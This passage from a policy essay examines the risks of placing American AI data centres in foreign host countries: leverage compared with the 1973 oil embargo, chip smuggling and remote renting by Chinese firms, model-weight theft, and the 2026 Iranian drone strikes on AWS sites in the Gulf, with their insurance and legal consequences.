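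That is an argument for sending chips in instalments, because the host then always has another shipment to lose. The reported Emirati deal works this way. It allows the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Instalments would protect Washington less if the host decided it already had enough chips.

A data centre's power supply remains useful after its chips become outdated. Leicht argues that a compute exporter's lasting advantage may be its ability to get chips running when other countries lack the electricity or permits. If American companies have nowhere else to install their next chips, withholding those chips from the host also hurts the companies. So as the old chips age, Washington regains leverage only to the extent that there is spare power at home or in other countries.

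### What the oil embargo achieved

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the oil exporters of the 1970s assumes those exporters had real power over the countries that bought their oil. Licklider tested this assumption in *The Power of Oil* (1988). In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers stopped oil shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. Most of them also cut their total exports and planned to cut a further 5% each month. They wanted other governments to make Israel withdraw from territory it had captured in 1967 and to support Palestinian rights.

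Licklider traced the policies of the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States towards the Arab-Israeli conflict from 1967 to 1982, using published material and interviews with officials, journalists and academics. The embargo changed these policies very little. The Dutch signed a European statement more sympathetic to the Palestinians, but it closely resembled a UN resolution they had supported the year before. Japan threatened to reconsider its relations with Israel but never did. The United States already wanted a negotiated settlement and continued to seek one.

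To succeed, a cut-off has to deprive the target of the product, damage its economy and hurt its leaders politically. The Arab oil embargo had trouble depriving its targets of oil, because producers outside the Arab group supplied them. It also had little political effect. No leading politician in the five countries Licklider studied seems to have changed position, and no major party attacked its government for failing to cope. Licklider explains that outside pressure tends to turn a dispute about policy into one about national independence, which makes it riskier for leaders to give in. An American president would have the same reason to refuse the demands of a data centre host that made public threats.

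A data centre host can target a cutoff more precisely than an oil exporter can, but would usually lose money by it. The host can switch off one company's building and leave the next one running, whereas an oil embargo, as the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *The Oil Weapon* notes, inevitably harms friendly countries too. But the oil exporters grew richer as they sold less, because the crisis helped them to quadruple the price. Licklider thought it so unusual for a sanction to enrich the countries imposing it that the precedent was unlikely to be repeated.

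Licklider thinks only one change may have been more than rhetoric, which was the refusal of European governments to let the United States use its bases on their territory to rearm Israel. The United States lost the use of its own facilities because a third party had put pressure on the hosts. China, a major trading partner of the Gulf states and a large buyer of their oil, could try to press them in a similar way to restrict American use of data centres on their territory, even if they had no quarrel with Washington.

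The exporters may also have gained something they had not publicly demanded. According to Origins' *The Yom Kippur War and the OPEC Oil Embargo*, the embargo ended on 19 March 1974 partly because Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told Saudi Arabia in mid-March that the United States was ready to supply it with new weapons. Kissinger (1974), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, advised President Nixon to say, if asked, that the embargo had been lifted "without condition". Licklider's conclusion about policy towards Israel can be right even if the embargo brought Saudi Arabia arms, but leverage may produce private concessions that outsiders find hard to detect.

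### Losing a tenth of the compute for a month

Hughes and Long argue in *Is There an Oil Weapon?* that the potential for coercion varies between parts of the oil market. It also varies between uses of compute.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 megawatts of AI data centres: one 100-megawatt site in a host country and thirty 30-megawatt sites elsewhere. If the host closes its site for 30 days, the developer loses 10% of its compute for that period, or 0.8% of a year's supply. At the price in the Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the lost compute is worth about $200 million.

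If all the sites serve customers, the damage depends on how busy they are. At 80% use, the closure displaces 80 megawatts of work and the other sites have 180 megawatts free. At 95% use, it displaces 95 megawatts and the others have only 45 free, so about 5% of customers' demand goes unmet.

Suppose the developer is 60 days into a 90-day training run when the host closes the site, and no other site is large enough to finish the run. Assume the new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, and that a later model will replace it on schedule, so the developer cannot recover a lost month. The outcome depends on whether the developer has stored a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, outside the country.

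| Use of the site | Effect of the 30-day closure | Developer's approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, all sites 80% busy | Other sites take over all the work | Almost nothing, apart from slower answers near the host |
| Serving customers, all sites 95% busy | 50 megawatts of demand goes unmet | $100 million of computing |
| Training, checkpoint stored elsewhere | Model arrives 30 days late | $1 billion |
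| Training, only checkpoint destroyed at the site | Run starts again; model arrives 90 days late | $3 billion |

If a company owned by the host state owned the chips and rented them out, the closure would cost it about $200 million in rent in every case. The host would therefore lose more than the developer if the site served customers, but the developer would lose at least five times as much as the host if the site was training a model. The second comparison assumes a $1 billion loss for the developer, and the gap would be narrower if the model were less profitable.

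A backup data centre limits how much the host can demand. Suppose one of the smaller sites could finish the run after all, at 30% of the speed. The remaining 30 days of work would take 100 days there, so the developer would move the run if it expected the closure to last more than 70 days. Even a permanent closure would delay the model by only about 70 days. Without a backup, the developer might have to wait about two years for a new site.

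These are losses to one company. Other American developers would continue their work while its model was delayed, so Washington would have less reason than the company to make concessions. That would change if the armed forces were waiting for the model, or if several developers trained their best models in the same country.

### Influence without a threat

A host may benefit from American dependence without threatening anyone. American officials may decide not to press a complaint about surveillance or ties with China if they know that a quarrel could disrupt American data centres. Companies with billions of dollars invested in the country may encourage them to drop it. Just Security observed in 2025 that AI companies had become powerful diplomatic actors after persuading the government that its interests matched theirs. It also warned that companies able to build in the Gulf would lobby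 less for faster permits at home, which would make the dependence harder to reverse.

The history of oil gives this idea some support. After the embargo, all five of Licklider's countries changed what they said about the conflict, especially about the Palestinians. Licklider attributed this mainly to the exporters' new wealth, because governments did not want to upset major customers. The oil supply itself was still an issue only in Britain and Japan. Similarly, Gulf money in American AI companies might have more influence than a threat to cut off their electricity. But business lobbies in all five countries had little success when they called for more pro-Arab policies during the embargo, so companies that want a softer policy do not always get one.

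The United States could also take on the defence of countries where its companies have built data centres. Official US strategy played down the Gulf, but CSIS argued shortly before the 2026 Iran war that compute would tie Washington to the region much more tightly than the strategy acknowledged. Gulf governments may be hoping for this. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor that AI was "the mother of all insurance policies", though Semafor called the theory untested. In 2025 Qatar obtained a non-binding American security guarantee and Saudi Arabia a defence agreement, but both arguably owed more to traditional lobbying than to investment.

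The war was a first test of that insurance. American data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain did not deter Iran from attacking, and Iran hit some of the data centres themselves. It is much harder to tell whether the data centres made the United States more willing to defend those countries, because it was already fighting Iran and had military bases and oil interests in the region long before it had AI data centres there.

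The same difficulty arises with peacetime favours. The United States agreed to large chip sales to the Emirates in May 2025 and has since let G42 buy chips without a licence, but it also wanted Emirati investment and hoped to keep the country away from Chinese suppliers. Clearer evidence would be a case in which two countries did something the United States normally punishes, and it punished the one with American data centres less severely. Such comparisons are hard to find because the Gulf states that host large AI projects also matter to the United States for their oil, money and military bases.

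## How chips, computing power and models could reach a rival through a host country

Unlike leverage, which a host government must decide to use, leakage can happen without any decision by that government and while its relations with Washington are good. It takes three forms. In diversion, somebody ships chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. In remote access, the chips stay where they are and a customer in China rents them over a network. In theft, a spy or hacker copies an American model's weights or research secrets.

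| | Diversion | Remote access | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival gains | Chips it controls for their working life | Computing power while the contract lasts, and any model trained with it | A finished model, which still needs chips to run |
| What the host can do | Check imports and exports, and prosecute smugglers | Make operators identify their customers, and limit who may rent | Protect the site from spies, or send its own |
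| Who may notice | Customs officers, suppliers and inspectors who count chips | The operator, if it knows who its customer really is | Possibly nobody |

### Chinese customers in Malaysia and its neighbours

Most of the evidence on diversion and renting comes from Southeast Asia. In November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. At full load, the 117 would draw about 23,500 megawatts, more than all the data centres built, started or planned in the Middle East. The Malaysian total is probably inflated, because operators reserve electricity well before they have customers for it. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that up to half of Southeast Asia's contracted future capacity might not materialise under the new American rules.

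The investment bank Natixis estimates that 32% of working data centre capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. According to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, the bank puts the share above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand but at about 15% in Singapore.

Other figures are harder to reconcile. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. But a source familiar with DayOne, a large data centre company, said that TikTok accounted for less than 40% of DayOne's bookings and used ordinary processors there, not AI chips. The Natixis estimate also covers data centres of every kind, so it shows how much Malaysia depends on Chinese business but not how many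 restricted chips Chinese companies use there.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch started from the diversions alleged by prosecutors and journalists, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. It combined the result with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each one sells. Reporters can find some of these dealers because they are looking for customers.

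The estimate depends heavily on how Epoch scales up the known cases to account for undetected diversion. Epoch assumed that outsiders detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a middle guess of 25%. That guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which chip smuggling may not resemble. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up about nine-tenths of the known total.

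American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that was passing servers on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly state only that $510 million worth of servers arrived there. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Most of the smuggling allegations in Epoch's list remain unproven in court, but a plea deal supports one of the smaller ones, in which 1,776 H100 chips apparently reached China through a company called Hao Global.

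Once a chip has left the United States legally, the host's customs service and police have the best chance of stopping it from going further. Malaysia's permit rule dates only from July 2025, so earlier shipments may have broken American law without breaking Malaysian law. Singapore has also brought criminal cases. In November 2026 it charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

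### The Megaspeed affair

Between 2023 and November 2025, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports that Epoch used. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of 50,000 is a main reason to suspect that chips went to China. But some of those chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites missing from Nvidia's catalogue, and Epoch's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

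The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected it and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the two departments announced no charges in their statement of 16 November 2026. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed on 24 November, 17 months after the inspection. Nine days before the blacklisting, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the Commerce Department was delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports.

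By then the case had led Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, to step down as chief executive for less than two weeks. He admitted to employees on 8 November that he had cheated on his wife, and resigned on 12 November. According to The New York Times, he had been involved with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. According to The Tech Portal's *Jensen Huang is back as Nvidia CEO* (2026), the board voted on 22 November to reinstate him after hearing from senior US officials, and said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that foreign intelligence targeted him.

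Neither the espionage allegation nor the smuggling allegation has been proven. CNN reported that American officials disagreed about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited Alice Huang, and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion. Beijing denies the espionage allegation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia reinstates Huang as CEO, shares surge*. PocketGamer.biz's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as president and CEO* reports that Nvidia looked into the smuggling allegation earlier and found no evidence of wrongdoing, though Nvidia was investigating one of its own customers.

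The 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia did find could also have helped a rival. If Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia remotely, as The New York Times alleges, it got their computing power without anyone smuggling them. Such rentals were generally legal at the time.

### Renting what China cannot buy

Until November 2026, American law let Chinese companies rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives several examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A Wall Street Journal investigation, cited in CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*, found that Chinese engineers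 had taken hard drives full of training data to Malaysian data centres.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including 1 million that it rents abroad. Before the new American rule, IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million of them rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Natixis, citing IFP, says about two-thirds of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. On these estimates, China now rents more compute than smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

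According to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), the IFP itself says that the amount of compute China rents is hard to measure, because cloud providers and data centre developers rarely reveal who their customers are. Its figures imply that renting adds about 28% to the compute China has by other means. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) argues that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that Washington cannot know how China uses this compute unless it makes providers identify their customers.

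Even when the total is large, a single renter may have too few chips to train a frontier model. Tan points out that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a new one. Renting is also unsuitable for autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, which need chips on site. But it is good enough for training frontier models and analysing intelligence, and a customer that loses its lease keeps any models it has trained.

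Host governments did little to cause this except allow a legal business. BIS could have included conditions on renting in its export licences, but for years it chose not to. Tan suggests this may have been deliberate, since Washington can cut off access suddenly only once and might prefer to wait until Chinese AI becomes more dangerous.

### Stealing a model

Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that foreign data centres make theft easier. They worry about colocation, where an American AI company may unknowingly rent space a few inches from a Chinese company's machines. Other tenants and maintenance contractors can get close to the equipment, and flaws in shared systems sometimes let one customer see into another's systems. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centres, but only about a fifth of its computing capacity.

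Shah and Feldman cite no theft of model weights from any data centre, American or foreign. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024 because it was near a nuclear missile base. They accept that tampering can happen anywhere but say it is much easier overseas, away from American oversight. But they also report that two Biden-era proposals, on checking cloud customers and on protecting stored weights, are effectively dead, and that the Trump administration shelved limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres. American safeguards may therefore be weaker than their comparison with overseas sites suggests.

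Remote hackers and software flaws are about equally dangerous at an American data centre and a foreign one with the same guards, staff checks and shared tenants. But at the foreign site, the host's intelligence service can also use local law to get into the building or put pressure on the staff. The same staff check may also reveal less abroad, because an American company has to rely on foreign records. If somebody steals a model, the host decides whether American investigators may enter the site.

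How much a foreign site adds to a developer's total risk of theft depends on how well the developer protects its other sites. If it kept a model at nine American sites, each with an independent 2% chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft a year would be about 17%. A tenth American site would raise it to 18%, while a foreign site three times as risky would raise it to 22%. If the developer built the foreign site but halved the risk at the other nine, the total would fall to 14%. These probabilities are invented, and a foreign site could be far more than three times as risky if its host spied for China. But with security as poor as Aschenbrenner describes, a developer might reduce its risk more by improving security at home than by refusing to build abroad.

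### What the host adds

When a company rents chips, its identity matters more than the country where the chips are located. Tencent could still rent chips in Japan, a close American ally. Natixis thinks the new American rule might also affect ByteDance's data centres in Finland, a NATO member. The rule does not even stop Chinese companies from leasing data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

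Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own territory. If so, American agencies could learn more about what a Chinese company was doing if it used a data centre in Virginia than if it used the same computing power in Johor. Tan lists this possible source of intelligence among the arguments against cutting off Chinese access to American clouds.

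A host country contributes most clearly through enforcement. Singaporean officers joined the inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, and Singapore has since barred Alice Huang from returning. Malaysia's trade minister doubted that any law allowed him to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The American blacklist had more effect. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix after Washington blacklisted the subsidiary.

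Malaysia also has more to lose than Singapore by turning Chinese customers away, because its share of capacity with links to China is about three times as large. Local lenders could suffer as well. Southeast Asian banks supplied 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans that the region's data centres have raised since 2023. Natixis cites a model in which a cluster of B200 chips funded mostly by debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. The owner of such a cluster could therefore be unable to repay the bank after losing one Chinese tenant.

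Even so, Malaysia's trade minister told operators on 18 November to follow American rules or leave the country. Malaysia therefore seems willing to act against Chinese customers partly because of American pressure. A host that needed American chips less might have responded differently.

The main risk from the host's intelligence service is theft. It could steal an American model for its own government's use or trade it to China. But a capable service that watched Chinese agents closely could also make the site safer. The published suspicions about Megaspeed concern Chinese intelligence, not Malaysia's or Singapore's, so the case offers little evidence about the risk of theft by a host's service.

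### Whether refusing sales helps Huawei

Critics of tighter controls argue that buyers who cannot get American chips, or who find the conditions too burdensome, will turn to Chinese chips. Tan adds that countries that switch might also drop American technical standards. Malaysia offers some support for the critics' argument. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the country was considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project despite an American warning about them. Huawei was also exploring sales in Egypt, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026).

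But Huawei has few chips to spare. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that month that it could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. It sends limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with the equivalent of 23 million H100s for Nvidia. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

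Huawei's entire production for 2026 is therefore smaller than the 1 million H100-equivalents that the IFP thinks China rents abroad. Large-scale exports would also leave Chinese AI developers with even fewer chips, an outcome that American export controls are meant to produce.

Huawei could still supply a few prominent projects. Epoch assumes that the company's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000. If Malaysia spent its whole $494 million on them, it would get about 25,000 chips, less than 2% of Huawei's output for the year. The chips may suit some buyers who want to run models, for which memory bandwidth is useful. At that price, they would offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but much less computing power per dollar.

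So far, Malaysia's data centre industry seems to be moving towards American customers. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to favour American customers and operators without links to China. American companies can still bring chips into Malaysia without a licence if they meet reporting requirements, so the country has not lost access to Nvidia's chips. The argument about Huawei would be stronger if Washington refused a country chips altogether, or if Huawei overcame its memory shortage.

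China can also respond in ways that do not depend on Huawei's output. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, partly because America had widened its export controls and partly because of American tariffs. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. Tan expects restrictions on renting to invite retaliation too.

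## Data centres as targets in war

Unlike smuggling or espionage, war can destroy a data centre, and the host government may be unable to protect it even if it wants to.

### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects struck an Emirati data centre belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators. A second Emirati site and one in Bahrain failed about 17 hours later, on 2 March, according to AWS's status log, though news reports often date all three strikes to 1 March. Drones hit both Emirati sites directly, while a drone strike nearby damaged the Bahraini one. AWS did not confirm that drones were responsible until a day and a half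 after the first strike, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

The failures spread well beyond Amazon. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) lists outages at banks, payment platforms and consumer apps across the Gulf. Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models, is among the disrupted Emirati services in Amazon's log.

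AWS kept lengthening its estimate of the repair time. On 1 March it expected repairs to take hours, and on 2 March at least a day. On 30 April it said that restoring normal operations in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates would take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in the first Emirati zone to fail. It is replacing the damaged Emirati equipment and has promised more news about Bahrain in early 2027. Both incidents were still open in mid-November.

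Amazon lost its Bahraini operation in stages. Drone activity reportedly disrupted it again in late March, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). In April, the loss of a second group of data centres made the entire service unavailable. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres there again after a ceasefire collapsed in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced on 21 July that they had targeted Amazon there, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). Customers had by then been without the service for about three months, so the missiles probably did them little further harm, though the strikes may have delayed repairs.

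Iranian state television said that the Guards attacked the data centres in March "to identify the role" they played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Nobody has published evidence that American forces used these buildings. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that American rules require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises otherwise. It suggests that any military use of the Gulf sites more likely involved running AI, for which delays matter more.

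Amazon is one of four companies that supply the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, and Fortune (2026) cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, during the strikes on Iran. But this military work could have run on machines thousands of kilometres from Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests motives that would apply even if the data centres held no military systems: to hurt America's Gulf allies, use up scarce air defence missiles and impose economic costs.

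Iran attacked data centres, and American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. Iranian news agencies later published a list of dozens of "enemy technology infrastructure" sites in the region, including data centres owned by large American companies. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map purportedly showing the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

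### Why a loyal host may not be enough

A host that wants leverage from threatening to close a data centre has to keep it intact, but an enemy can gain by destroying it. The prospect of losing rent and further deliveries of American chips might restrain a host, but it did not restrain Iran, which had neither to lose.

Choosing friendly host countries reduces the risk that data centres will be seized, but not necessarily the risk that they will be attacked, and a host's friendship with the United States may even attract attacks. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Emirates' support for the United States in the war probably helped them get easier access to American chips, but it gave Iran another reason to attack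 them.

A company can seek compensation from the country that hosts its data centre, but the host does not guarantee the data centre's safety. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, explain that investment treaties often promise foreign investors "full protection and security", which obliges the host to use due diligence. A government that made a serious effort to stop a drone attack and failed might owe the owner nothing. Many treaties also have exceptions for national security.

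### What protection can buy

*Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes large data centres as difficult to hide and extremely costly to secure against military attack. Their owners designed them as commercial buildings. Security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM estimated that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers, which cannot stop a drone, cost $5–20 million a site, and that advanced security could take up to 5% of construction costs.

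Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Emirati officials were redesigning the Abu Dhabi campus. The later phases would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground, instead of one site of 26 square kilometres. The most sensitive facilities might go inside mountains. Officials also want interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and schedules.

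These measures can reduce the damage from an attack, but some risks remain. An interceptor used to protect a data centre is unavailable for a port, a city or an air base, and if RUSI is right about Iran's motives, the attacks were partly meant to make its opponents use up interceptors. A site with strong walls still needs outside power and staff. The Bahraini facility failed after a near miss, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

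### What war does to the price

Many commercial insurance policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of separate war cover in the Gulf rose from about $260,000 before the war to $5 million after the fighting began. Insurers also reduced the amount of cover they would sell, so an owner might be unable to insure a whole AI campus even at the higher price.

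The same study, whose baseline model ranks the Emirates first of ten countries, gives two scenarios for how war would affect a 100-megawatt data centre there. The dollar figures for insurance in the table are illustrative and assume a capital cost of $3 billion, in line with the reported $30 billion for Stargate UAE's first gigawatt.

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | 6 months | 12 months |
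| Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Annual war insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% (about $15 million) | 1% (about $30 million) |
| Returns compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged war scenario, the Emirates fall to sixth place. An 18-month delay without higher insurance and construction costs would drop them only to fourth. In the model, those higher costs together therefore do more harm than another six months of delay, although the study otherwise finds speed to be the most important factor.

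The study's insurance assumptions may be too low. If an owner insured the full $3 billion at the reported wartime price of 5% every year, it would cost $150 million annually, five times the amount in the prolonged scenario. The estimate does not include the length of cover, and the price may have fallen after the first shock. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues published the study in June, before the ceasefire collapsed, and described their figures as highly uncertain.

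Premiums also give a rough idea of the risk. An insurer that charges 1% a year for cover against total loss will lose money if the yearly chance of destruction is higher than 1%. A yearly chance of 1% gives a site an 11% chance of destruction within the twelve years that the model covers, and a yearly chance of 5% gives it a 46% chance. Insurance can pay for new chips, but it cannot restore records that a customer stored only at that site.

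### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war allows armies to attack military objectives and forbids them to attack civilian objects. A data centre is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

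In its analysis of the Amazon strikes, Just Security argues that a data centre becomes a lawful target only if the building itself serves the army, for example by storing intelligence or running an AI model for military operations. A contract between the cloud company and the army is not enough. Nor is past use, so a site does not become a target merely because it trained a language model that the army later adopted. Inference sites may therefore have less legal protection than training campuses, though a campus that is due to train or update military models could also be a target.

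The attacker must establish the facts beforehand and, on the prevailing view, treat the site as civilian if in doubt. If Iran attacked to learn what the data centres did, as its state television's wording suggests, it broke this rule. Just Security considers it more likely that Iran suspected military use. In that case, the legality of the strikes depends partly on how strong Iran's evidence was.

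Lawyers disagree most about buildings that serve an army and civilians at once. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a military objective, and that an attacker who cannot hit the military part separately does not have to weigh the damage to civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must weigh that damage, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable physical harm elsewhere, such as injuries to patients after a hospital loses its systems. Inconvenience alone does not count under either view, so the attacker need not consider bank customers who cannot see their accounts unless they suffer physically as a result.

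*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) takes a stricter position, judging that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. It adds that even proven military use might not have justified them, since a drone cannot pick out the military servers in a shared building. It relies partly on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, which condemns cyberattacks on mostly civilian data centres when the attacker could have used a more precise cyber weapon. That reasoning is less decisive when the attacker has no precise way to reach the servers. The digital rights organisation SMEX argues that data centres should not count as lawful targets at all. But another Just Security article explains that calling a facility "critical" or "essential" does not give it legal protection if it meets the definition of a military objective.

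UNIDIR says that backups elsewhere should not affect whether destroying a data centre offers a definite military advantage. Just Security agrees that attacking one copy still offers an advantage, but says the advantage is smaller, which makes it easier to show that the civilian harm was excessive.

Under the American interpretation, an enemy could treat a whole building as a target if part of it was running military operations. This is a problem for American cloud companies because, according to Fortune, the Pentagon's cloud runs on the same commercial infrastructure that serves banks and ride-hailing apps. UNIDIR warns that this could spread a war to neutral countries that host some of that infrastructure.

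Governments can reduce the danger by keeping military computing separate from civilian computing. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Amazon also makes self-contained modules for the US Department of Defense. But Israel argues that commercial clouds give its forces capabilities that state-owned data centres cannot match, and Hickey and colleagues think that many technology companies cannot yet separate military from civilian work. Separation also protects a civilian site only if the enemy believes the site is separate and cares about the law. Euronews (2026) quotes Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute as saying that future attacks on data centres are "very likely".

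### What the strikes imply for where to build

AWS divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres, so that a single failure should not take down the whole region. It designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and the service continued normally after the first strike in the Emirates. It began to fail when a second of the region's three zones went down. In the 17 hours between the strikes, AWS had advised customers to move to another zone in the Emirates or to a different region. Customers who moved to the zone that was hit next had to move again.

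This design works well against independent accidents. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing in a given week, the chance of losing at least two in the same week would be about 1 in 3,400. That calculation no longer applies when an enemy attacks the cloud company, because the enemy will try to hit several zones. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, also stresses that several zones failed at once.

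Copies in other countries worked much better. AWS says most of its Bahraini customers had moved out before the second zone failed in April. Those who lost data had kept it only in Bahrain. A law that requires companies to store data locally can therefore leave a bank with no safe copy, unless it also permits an encrypted backup abroad. A state that runs its own servers has a harder problem than Amazon's customers, since it may have no foreign data centre ready to take over the work.

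Backups cannot replace lost computing power if an AI developer's other sites are full. Spreading capacity across several sites limits the loss. If an attack disabled two of ten equal sites, the developer would lose 20% of its capacity, while an attack on a single campus might disable all of it. However, more sites need guards, power connections and air defences, and a company cannot easily use scattered chips to train one large model.

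The distance between sites matters as much as their number. The Emirates' revised plan would prevent one attack from disabling the whole project, but every site would remain within range of Iranian missiles. Amazon's separate zones in the same small country shared this weakness. Sites in several distant countries would be better protected, at least for work that does not need to be near its users.

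The attacks do not rule out building data centres in the Gulf. They came during one war, which began with American and Israeli strikes, and the future risk depends heavily on relations between the United States and Iran. Gulf customers also need some computing nearby. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees no reason to stop building, and told EnterpriseAM that Ukraine had shown how to build computing infrastructure while under attack. But Ukraine also moved government data abroad, so its example is a better argument for local services with foreign backups than for a huge training campus within missile range.

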